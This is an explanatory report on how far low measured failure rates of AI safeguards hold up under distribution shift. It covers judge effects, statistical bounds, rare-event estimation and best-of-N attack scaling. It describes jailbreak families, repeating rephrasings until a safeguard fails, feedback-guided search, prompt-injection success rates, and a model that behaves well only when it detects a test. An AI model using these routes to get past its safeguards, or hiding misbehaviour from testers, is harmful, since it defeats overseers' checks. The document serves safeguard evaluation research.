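# Low Failure Rates and the Robustness of AI Safeguards Under Changed Conditions

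## What safeguards do and what a failure rate measures

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. AI developers test their safeguards before they release a model, and they usually report the percentage of harmful requests that the model helped with. For recent models this rate is often low, sometimes under one percent. It is harder to know how much a low rate shows about later use, because the public will use languages, tasks and attacks that the testers did not try. The problem involves both machine learning and statistics. It also resembles an older dispute in philosophy about whether having only a small chance of disaster is the same as being safe.

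### The main kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests and rewards it for declining them or offering something safe instead. Classifiers are separate models that score a user's input or the main model's output and block the exchange when the score passes a threshold. In account monitoring, the developer searches past traffic for signs of misuse, which may appear only across many conversations, and can then restrict or close an account. Developers also write safety instructions into the system prompt (standing text that precedes every conversation) and release some models only to vetted customers.

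A deployed product usually combines several safeguards, so a failure rate always applies to a particular combination. For example, the *System Card* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model offered under two names. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the successor pair, released in November.

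Anthropic tested the September model with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. The share was 94.67% through the programming interface with no system prompt, and 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai with a near-final version of the site's system prompt. The failure rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference with the same model weights. Both tests left out the real-time detectors and offline monitoring that Anthropic runs in production, so neither number is the failure rate of the whole system that customers use.

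### What counts as a failure

In that test, a response failed if it facilitated the requested harm, and Anthropic deliberately graded strictly. Many of the failing answers about illegal drugs discouraged drug use but then gave procedural detail, and a public health worker might consider some of them good answers.

The opposite error is over-refusal, in which the model turns down a harmless request. Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign test prompts through the programming interface and 0.34% of them on claude.ai, where it also gave fewer harmful answers. A safeguard that blocked everything would have a failure rate of zero, so the failure rate means little without the over-refusal rate. Academic papers on defences rarely give both rates, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of how researchers test language models.

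Researchers who study attacks also have to define what counts as success. They usually study jailbreaks, which are inputs, or ways of producing inputs, that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak might count as successful when the response breaks a policy, when it merely contains no refusal, when it gives useful help towards a forbidden goal, or when someone completes the harmful task with it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) list these four meanings in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and ask evaluators to state which one they use.

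In practice, different meanings of "failure" can give different results. An outside testing firm hired by Anthropic reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reviewed them and found that its policy permitted every individual request. Yet four of the sessions ended in a working exploit, with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. The safeguard handled each response as its designers intended, but a count of completed exploits would have recorded four failures.

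### The expected failure rate

Suppose the definition of failure is fixed. Let f(x) be the probability that the safeguard fails on input x; it is a probability because most models respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Let P be the evaluation distribution, the mix of inputs in the test together with their frequencies. The expected failure rate is then

R(P) = Σ P(x) · f(x),

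the probability of failure on an input drawn from P. Nobody observes R(P) directly. A tester runs n inputs, counts k failures, and reports k/n as an estimate.

The attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of this sort for a test made up of attacks, giving the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that end in a harmful response. Papers more often count requests, and the two shares can differ widely when each request gets many attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an ASR has no clear meaning until someone states what it estimates. They say this requires a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

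The tester sets the frequencies in P, which can largely determine R(P). Suppose a safeguard fails on 0.1% of harmful requests in English and 10% of those in a rarely tested language. If P has 99 English requests for every one in the other language, R(P) is about 0.2%. If P has equal numbers of each, R(P) for the same safeguard is about 5%.

A change in the mix is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the inputs or circumstances of the test and those that come later. Each language in this example is a condition, a kind of circumstance in which the safeguard may have to work. A subject, an attack family or a type of task would also be a condition. Breadth is the range of conditions under which the failure rate stays below a stated limit. At a limit of 1%, the imaginary safeguard covers one of its two conditions, whatever the mix.

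### Five choices behind a reported figure

A tester chooses the requests, the attacks applied to them, the number of attempts, how to sample responses, and the judge that labels each response harmful or not. These choices determine P and how f is measured.

A benchmark can count a reasonable answer as a failure, because some of the requests it labels harmful may not be clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier benchmark. Without any attack, models had complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with as many as 94% in some categories. But one of the prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about politics, the team judged that one clearly broke the policy the benchmark cited, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine.

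Other lists are too uniform. Beyer and colleagues found that the common public datasets hold mostly 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often test on only a subset, in some papers just 40 or 50 prompts, and say little about how they chose it. One of the larger sets, with 1,920 prompts, repeats a single sentence pattern about twenty times with one phrase changed. Prompts in these datasets are mostly short, single-turn and in English. Beyer and colleagues suspect that this narrowness helps explain why quite simple attacks, such as translating the request, have worked. Developers' private test sets can be broader (Anthropic's covers seven languages), but outsiders cannot inspect them.

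An attack's success rate depends on small details of its code as well as on the strength of its method. Beyer and colleagues ran a well-known automated attack on the same model with and without an easily missed formatting error. The attack succeeded 63% of the time with the error and 91% of the time without it. Anyone who had made that error would have overestimated the model's robustness.

The number of attempts allowed per request changes what a failure rate measures, because a safeguard that blocks a request on one attempt may fail on a later one. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first attack had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while the second had one.

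Sampling, the way a model picks each word, is easier to overlook. Much research uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word and so gives one fixed answer. Deployed chatbots usually choose words with some randomness, and Beyer and colleagues warn that a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still produce harmful answers a fair part of the time in use. An average can also hide the effect of randomness. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled responses from Llama 2, an older open model, to 100 harmful requests. The mean chance that a response was harmful stayed near 20% under most settings, but more randomness lowered the chance for many requests and raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above it.

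### The judge

Human graders are slow and expensive, so most studies use a program to label responses, and the choice of program can affect the results more than any other factor. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They judged the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases. A classifier fine-tuned on human preferences between answers gave a risk score. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, scored whether each response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

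| Attack type | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Requests with no attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Each single-attack figure is a share of 150 cases, from 50 requests on each of three models. Attacks through low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, succeeded in 144 cases by keyword matching, ranking first of eight attacks, and in 4 by the Qwen3 judge, ranking last. The keyword count is clearly the worse guide for this attack. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

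In the other rows, it is harder to tell which judge is right. The classifier counted no successes for fictional scenarios where the Qwen3 judge counted 56, so one judge is not simply stricter than the other. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting, and some of the attacks used the same model to guide their search. The study is also small, and the full run was not repeated. Its results show that the choice of judge can reverse a ranking, but they do not establish the true rates.

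Changing the language model used as judge can have an effect of similar size. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports attack success rates from 6% to 88% for the same attack on the same target, depending on which model was the judge. The judge also guided the attack, so each figure comes from a separate run, and the range reflects differences in both the scoring and the attack itself.

Judge error has a simple form when each request gets one response. Let α be the true rate of harmful responses, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The expected report, as Chouldechova and colleagues write it, is

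E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

When failures are rare, the judge's false alarms can make up most of the reported rate. If the true failure rate α is 0.1% and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the expected reported rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. If the judge instead raises no false alarms but misses half the harmful responses, the expected reported rate is 0.05%, half the true rate. A very low published rate may therefore be partly due to a judge that misses harmful responses.

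Even when two systems are graded by the same judge, its errors may not cancel out, because judges make different mistakes on different models. Beyer and colleagues reworked OpenAI's published comparison of its model o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. Under the automated judge, o1 refused correctly about 87.5% of the time and Sonnet 78.9%, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.004). Under human graders, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference well within chance (p ≈ 0.38). Besides this public comparison, OpenAI had larger internal tests to support its broader conclusion.

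### Three claims in one number

"The safeguard fails on fewer than 1% of harmful requests" can mean that the safeguard rarely failed in a particular test. In that sense, the statement is true if the judge graded the responses reliably and the failures were counted correctly, but it applies only to that test.

A low failure rate can describe a safeguard's performance on the inputs tested, but people more often use it to claim that the safeguard would rarely fail on further inputs of the same kind. *New Report*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presents a technical publication of February 2026, makes this distinction for AI benchmarks in general. It separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider margins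 of error because the test questions are only a sample from that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The margins of error are considerable at the usual sample sizes. With 75 failures in 150 prompts, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. If n independent prompts produce no failure, the relevant number is the 95% upper limit on R(P), which is the value p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. That gives about 3% for 100 prompts and 1% for 313. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Even these figures are optimistic because they assume that the prompts are independent draws from P, and twenty variations on one sentence provide much less information than twenty separate requests.

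A further claim is that the safeguard will hold under other conditions, such as another language, a longer task or an attack devised after the test. Testing more prompts of the same kind narrows the interval around R(P) but does not measure R(Q), the failure rate under some other distribution Q. Chouldechova and colleagues liken attack success rates to survival rates in drug trials. The comparison also applies here, since a trial that enrols ten times as many adults gives a more precise estimate for adults but does not measure survival in children.

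This claim about other conditions is the one this report examines. It also matters most to anyone deciding whether to release a model, since Beyer and colleagues are surely right that real prompts need not come from the simple distribution behind a benchmark. Inferring R(Q) from R(P) requires either an assumption about how far Q can lie from P or evidence gathered under the new conditions, and the test supplied neither.

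## What a low failure rate implies when the distribution changes

A developer who has measured a low R(P) and expects a low R(Q) relies on three premises:

1. The tester drew inputs independently from P and labelled the responses correctly, so the count of failures supports an upper limit on R(P).
2. The safeguard and the definition of failure stay the same after the test. In symbols, f(x) does not change.
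3. Inputs on which the safeguard tends to fail are not much more frequent under Q than under P.

If all of these hold, R(Q) must be low too. A larger test drawn from P strengthens only the premise about sampling.

The premise that f stays fixed may not hold. Developers update their models and revise their policies on harmful content, and either change can create failures on inputs that passed the test. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case in which the inputs barely change but the correct answer changes for every one of them, so the error rate goes from 0 to 100%. From here on, f stays fixed and only the mix of inputs changes.

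People often replace the premise about frequency with the vaguer premise that Q is close to P, which is too weak if "close" has its usual statistical meaning.

### How one failing input can undo a low rate

A standard measure of closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. At a distance of 0.01, the frequency of any kind of input differs by at most one percentage point between the two distributions.

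Suppose that R(P) is 1 in 100,000 and that the safeguard always fails on some particular input, x*. Let Q produce x* one time in a hundred and otherwise draw from P:

Q = 0.99 P + 0.01 (all mass on x*).

Take any set of inputs S. If S contains x*, then Q(S) − P(S) = 0.01 × (1 − P(S)). If it does not, the difference is −0.01 × P(S). Neither can exceed 0.01 in size, so the total variation distance is at most 0.01. The new failure rate is

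R(Q) = 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01001,

or about 1%, a thousand times the old one. If the safeguard failed on x* only half the time, the new rate would be about 0.5%.

This argument holds however common or rare x* is under P, even if its probability is zero and no test drawn from P would include it.

Majumdar (2026) proves the general version, called the "small-mass shift lemma", in *The Relativity of AGI*, a paper on whether a machine can count as generally intelligent without reference to a particular mix of tasks. The lemma applies to any system that fails on at least one task. For every η between 0 and 1, some distribution within total variation distance η of the original assigns a probability of at least η to the tasks the system fails.

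The theorem built on the lemma requires a shift larger than the failure rate that the claim tolerates, so it does not prove Majumdar's conclusion that arbitrarily small shifts can overturn a claim of broad competence. If a developer tolerates a 5% failure rate and the true rate under P is 1%, a shift of less than four percentage points cannot push the rate above that limit. The lemma matters most for strict limits. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, a shift of 1 in 10,000 can be enough to exceed it.

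The lemma also needs a failing input x* to exist. This is a safe assumption for current language models, since even the better of Anthropic's two test results for its September model was a failure rate of 0.47%. A developer whose testers found no failures still could not conclude that no x* exists. Gokavarapu and colleagues show this with a model that misbehaves on a tiny fraction ε of its inputs and an attacker who tries N inputs at random. The attacker misses every bad input with probability (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in a million and N is 10,000, the attacker finds nothing 99% of the time.

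Gokavarapu and colleagues say that inferring robustness from failed attacks requires a "covering" assumption, which is that either any failing set has at least some known size or the search provably leaves nothing out. Even without this assumption, ten thousand random attempts without a success put a 95% upper limit of about 0.03% on the failure rate under the attacker's own distribution. But this limit again applies only to a fixed distribution P, and an attacker who learns from each attempt does not keep to one distribution.

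### Bounds that hold under a shift

Total variation distance does give a guarantee:

|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

If the safeguard either always or never fails on any given input, R(P) and R(Q) are the probabilities that P and Q give to the set of failing inputs. By definition, these differ by at most the total variation distance (TV). If f takes values in between, then for any threshold t between 0 and 1, the probabilities that P and Q give to the set of inputs where f(x) is above t also differ by at most TV. Averaging these probabilities over all thresholds gives R(P) and R(Q), so the same limit applies.

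The example with x* almost reaches this limit, so the distance alone cannot give a much better guarantee. However, the bound is often loose. The imaginary safeguard in the previous section failed on 0.1% of English requests and 10% of requests in a rarely tested language. When the mix of the two moved from 99:1 to 50:50, a distance of 0.49, the bound allowed a failure rate of up to 49%, but the actual rate was about 5%.

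A better bound uses the ratio between the two frequencies of each input. Suppose Q(x) is never more than k times P(x). Then

R(Q) = Σ Q(x) · f(x) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] · P(x) · f(x) ≤ k · R(P).

In the language example, the rarer language goes from 1% of requests to 50%, so k is 50. With R(P) at 0.2%, the bound is 10%, twice the actual failure rate. The ratio also explains what went wrong with x*. If x* accounted for the whole failure rate under P, its probability was 1 in 100,000 under P and about 1 in 100 under Q. The distributions were close in total variation, but k was about 1,000, and k · R(P) equals the safeguard's 1% failure rate under Q.

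A special case covers a group of inputs that was already part of the test. Suppose P is a blend in which Q has the share w and some remainder Q′ has the rest. Then R(P) = w · R(Q) + (1 − w) · R(Q′). The last term cannot be negative, so

R(Q) ≤ R(P)/w.

If Swedish requests made up 2% of a test and the overall failure rate was 0.1%, the failure rate in Swedish was at most 5%. If they had made up only 0.1% of the test, the overall failure rate could have been 0.1% even if every Swedish request had failed.

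This is why a broad test distribution provides assurance. Suppose a test covers twenty languages at 5% each and has an overall failure rate of 0.1%. The failure rate is then at most 2% in each language and in any mixture of them, including mixtures that nobody foresaw. A test almost entirely in English would not support this claim, even with the same overall failure rate. But spreading the test over forty languages halves each language's share and doubles the bound to 4%, so the tester needs a lower R(P) to guarantee 2%.

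These ratios have to be finite, but new kinds of input can make them infinite. Suppose a fraction ε of Q falls on inputs where the ratio exceeds k, perhaps because P never produced them. In the worst case the safeguard fails on all of those inputs, so R(Q) ≤ k · R(P) + ε. If the test left out the kind of input that makes up one request in fifty, this upper bound on the failure rate can't be less than 2%, however well the safeguard does on the other forty-nine.

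To say anything about inputs outside P, one has to assume that similar inputs lead to similar results. Gokavarapu and colleagues prove a bound of this type:

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + ρ · L.

Here ρ is the average distance inputs would have to move to turn P into Q, and L is the most that the expected loss can change per unit of distance. For some kinds of neural network, software can compute a guaranteed upper limit on L. For language models, it is difficult to find a useful measure of distance between prompts. Translating a request preserves its meaning, so a distance based on meaning would place the two versions close together, yet a safeguard may refuse one and answer the other. L would then be very large, and the bound would be too loose to be informative.

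### What 3,000 tests are worth

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 independent inputs from P and sees no failures. By the 3/n rule, R(P) is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If no input is more than 100 times as common in use as it was in the test, the bound on R(Q) is 100 × 0.1% = 10%.

To lower that bound to 0.1%, the tester would need about 300,000 failure-free tests. Someone who could already sample from Q would get the 10% bound from about 30 failure-free tests. In the worst case, then, the tester needs 100 times as many tests as someone sampling from Q to get the same bound.

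Engineers of nuclear protection systems have dealt with this problem for decades. Such a system must shut the reactor down when it receives a "demand", such as a sudden change in pressure. Its operational profile lists the classes of demand and how often each occurs in service. The primary protection system at the British power station Sizewell B was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. According to *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016), the functional safety standard IEC 61508 allows this kind of inference on several conditions, including that the test distribution equals the distribution of demands in operation and that the testers can detect every failure.

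Bishop and Povyakalo examine how well the bound holds when the two profiles differ. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, and then ten percentage points of demand move from the most common class to the rarest.

| Class | Tests passed | Share of tests | Share of later demand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 1 |
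| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.8 |

Before the change, the 95% bound is 0.1%. Afterwards, the largest ratio gives a bound of 5.1%, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%, forty times the original. The bound rises this much because only six tests covered class 3. A system that failed on 39% of class 3 demands would still pass all six about 5% of the time. Class 3 makes up 10.2% of demands after the change, so those failures alone would produce an overall failure rate of 4.0%.

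The engineers can fix this with relatively few extra tests if they know which classes need them. With 300 more tests on class 3, a tenth of the original number, the worst bound for any ten-point change in the profile falls to about 0.22%. With 300 more on every class, the original 0.1% bound holds for all such changes. Engineers who know nothing about the future profile have to allow for all demand falling in one class. A 0.1% bound then requires about 3,000 failure-free tests in each class by Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, or 15,000 for these five.

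An AI developer could apply the same method to languages, subjects or types of task, but the calculation assumes that the mix of demands within each class stays the same when the frequencies of the classes change. This assumption is more plausible for a nuclear plant, which has a fairly settled list of things that can go wrong, than for a chatbot. A class such as "requests in Swedish" might contain short single questions in the test and long conversations in use. Calculating k for individual prompts would avoid the assumption, but most of users' exact prompts will never have appeared in any test, so k would be enormous or infinite. In practice, any claimed value of k depends on a judgement about which differences between prompts matter.

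The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives conservative bounds from failure-free testing without this assumption, by including the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation. This fixes the problem with estimating R(P) but does not address the relation between P and Q.

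### The limits of testing in safety-critical software

Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate even without a shift. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked out what testing could establish for software such as aircraft controls. They start from the fact that software does not wear out. A program handles each input correctly or incorrectly, and the randomness comes from the inputs its environment supplies. A software failure rate, like R(P), therefore describes a program together with its environment.

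Suppose a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Testing until the first failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the improvement engineers see as they fix bugs. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 98% per input to 0.08% over six rounds of repair. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

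Another approach is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of the program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, but two fail together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than independence would predict. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Researchers who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

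Multiplying the failure rates of layered AI safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. If refusal training fails on 1% of attacks and a classifier misses 1%, the combined rate under independence is 0.01%. But if both are weak on the same requests, such as those in a language with little training data, the combined rate could be as high as 1%. A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing the layers together, but this takes far more tests to see any failures.

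Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that testing, trends in reliability, redundancy and good engineering practice, even combined, would fall short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought the basic message still held, but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence the testers can gather.

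Language models are in some ways easier to test than aircraft, because a tester can run many copies at once and doesn't have to wait for a flight to end. Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible for other software, and that as the number of tests grew, other doubts became more important, such as whether the test set-up was realistic and whether the program that labelled the failures was trustworthy. For AI safeguards, the doubt about labelling is already serious at failure rates around 0.1%, where a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures.

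### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

The bound R(Q) ≤ k · R(P) gives a reason to care about failure rates far below what a user would notice. Suppose a developer makes P so broad that k is a million for any plausible later distribution. Guaranteeing R(Q) under 0.1% then requires an R(P) below one in a billion, and confirming that by direct testing would take three billion inputs without a failure. A method that estimates such probabilities with fewer samples would make very broad test distributions useful.

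The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, has studied this problem as low probability estimation. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) mention distribution shift as a main motive, along with the number of inputs that a deployed system receives. Their hardest case is a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. A tester could choose a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible later input at least a small probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action under it. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be very strict, or the strange inputs in such a distribution would trigger it by accident.

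Ordinary sampling cannot estimate a probability far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, because the event will almost certainly not appear in the sample. The tester therefore cannot distinguish a probability of one in 10 billion from one 10 billion times smaller. Wu and Hilton compared two alternatives to ordinary sampling.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, chosen to make the rare event common, and then corrects for the change. If an input is 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under P, each failure on it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The bound with k uses the same identity in the opposite direction. The method has to find failing inputs before it can count them, and like any search, it can miss them.

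Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without searching for inputs that produce it. The method runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records its activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its output. The main version splits each set of activations into two parts and joins every first part to every second part. This gives n² artificial cases, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the rare output. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

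The experiment used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely next token. Inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. Wu and Hilton established the true probabilities from about 4 billion samples and chose events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then gave each method about 65,000 runs of the model to estimate these probabilities. Importance sampling performed best, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

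That ranking is less reliable than it looks. The methods sometimes gave an estimate of exactly zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which nobody has for a deployed model. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and inputs with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often found no triggering input for the rarest events and estimated the probability of those events as zero, an especially dangerous error in a safety test.

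Parulekar and Liu also tried a new estimator that approaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be the result of nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, which is easy to measure. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than the older form of activation extrapolation on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. The best estimator therefore depends on which error would be worse for the user. For a safeguard against catastrophic misuse, a method that tends to overestimate seems preferable.

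There is some evidence that one can avoid sampling altogether. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also from the Alignment Research Center, describes how to calculate the average output of a simple type of neural network from its weights. For wide networks, this method needs substantially less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The networks were untrained and had random weights, so the result is still a long way from applying to a trained language model.

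*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model's randomly sampled answers to a single query are harmful. The method samples from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then reweights the results to recover the original model's rate. With 1,000 samples per query, the estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling, which needs many more. The method estimates f(x), the chance of failure on one known input. To estimate R(Q), a developer still has to know which inputs people will send.

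## Attackers who choose their inputs and try again

Attackers choose which inputs to send and how many times to send them. Even if a safeguard has a low average failure rate, they can get past it by repeating an attempt until the safeguard happens to fail, or by searching for inputs on which it fails often.

### Repetition and search

Suppose a safeguard fails on a certain request with probability p each time someone sends it, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one failure in N attempts is

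1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.001, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000, and 95% after 3,000. The last figure follows from the 3/n rule, since 3/n = 0.001 when n = 3,000.

A safeguard's average failure rate across many requests does not determine how much an attacker can gain by repeating one of them. Two safeguards could both fail 0.1% of the time on average. An "even" safeguard would have a 0.1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request, while a "patchy" one would always fail on 0.1% of requests and never on the rest.

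| | Even safeguard | Patchy safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Requests broken with one attempt each | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Requests broken with 1,000 attempts each | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a successful attempt works again | 0.1% | 100% |

An attacker who wants help with one particular request would rather face the even safeguard, because it eventually lets any request through if the attacker keeps retrying. The patchy safeguard blocks 999 in 1,000 requests however often they are retried. But an attacker who tries different requests against it will find one that gets through after about 1,000 tries on average, and that request will then work every time, for anyone who knows it. The first success takes just as many tries on average against the even safeguard, but it does not make later ones easier.

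The patchy safeguard looks better if the failing requests are few and fairly harmless, but much worse if the failures depend on wording. A person can phrase one harmful request in countless ways, and if the safeguard always fails on 0.1% of phrasings of every request, an attacker who keeps trying new phrasings will get every request through.

Feedback can make such a search much faster than random guessing. A lock with nine digits has a billion combinations, but if each wheel clicked at the right digit, a thief would need at most 90 tries. A model's responses are a much noisier signal than a click, but an attacker may still learn from a partial or hesitant refusal what to try next. The failure rate on random inputs is then a poor guide to how long the search will take.

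Testers can tell even failures from patchy ones by sending each request more than once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a strict count in which a request is broken only if every attempt succeeds. With two attempts per request, the even safeguard would score one in a million and the patchy one still one in a thousand.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) define ASR@N in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* as the expected share of requests that an attacker breaks at least once in N attempts. If each attempt on request i succeeds with probability θᵢ, ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − θᵢ)^N over all requests. For a given average θ, ASR@N grows fastest when every request has the same θ. Any variation in θ between requests slows this growth, because further attempts add little on requests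 that the attacker has almost certainly broken already.

Published results on prompt injection show how much variation in risk between cases can matter. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If every case had carried the same 17.8% risk and the attempts had been independent, that chance would have reached 86% after only ten attempts. So the cases must have differed widely, or successive attempts were far from independent. Extra safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment,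 all 200 attempts failed even without extra safeguards.

At lower rates, the growth comes closer to the simple formula. Anthropic reports results for newer models on a benchmark of 1,804 injection attacks collected from public competitions. Fable 5 failed 0.6% of the time against one attempt, 4.9% against ten and 6.5% against fifteen. If every attempt had carried the same risk, the rate at fifteen would have been about 8.6%. Fable 5.1 did better, at 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0%, but its rate at fifteen attempts was 4.1% for graphical interfaces and 0.3% for coding. Reporting only Fable 5.1's single-attempt average would understate the fifteen-attempt rate for graphical interfaces, its weakest surface, by a factor of about forty.

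Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have looked for a law that would let them forecast ASR@N from fewer attempts. Feng and colleagues assume that the θᵢ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken is then roughly

C / N^α,

where C and α are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law. If α is 0.5, for example, four times as many attempts halve the unbroken share. The exponent α depends on the most resistant requests, and is small when many of them have failure rates close to zero.

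Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to forecast the attack success rate within 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000). Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the attack that does better on a single attempt may not stay ahead over repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack started behind another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. They warn that the fitted constants are specific to the chosen requests, attack and judge, and may change with different requests.

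*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) challenged the idea of a fixed exponent. The experiments used five open-weight models and up to 400 harmful prompts. For two of the models, Biroli made 10,000 random variations of each prompt and measured how quickly the share of prompts with no successful variation fell as attempts increased. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

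According to Biroli, this happens because the logarithms of the failure rates roughly follow a bell curve, which implies fewer extremely resistant prompts than the Beta distribution does. Persistent attackers therefore get through them sooner. A defender who measures the exponent over the first hundred attempts and treats it as constant will overestimate how many prompts still resist after ten thousand. When fitted to at most 100 variations per prompt, Biroli's model predicted the share of prompts still resisting after many more variations to within a factor of about 1.2 on both models. The Beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

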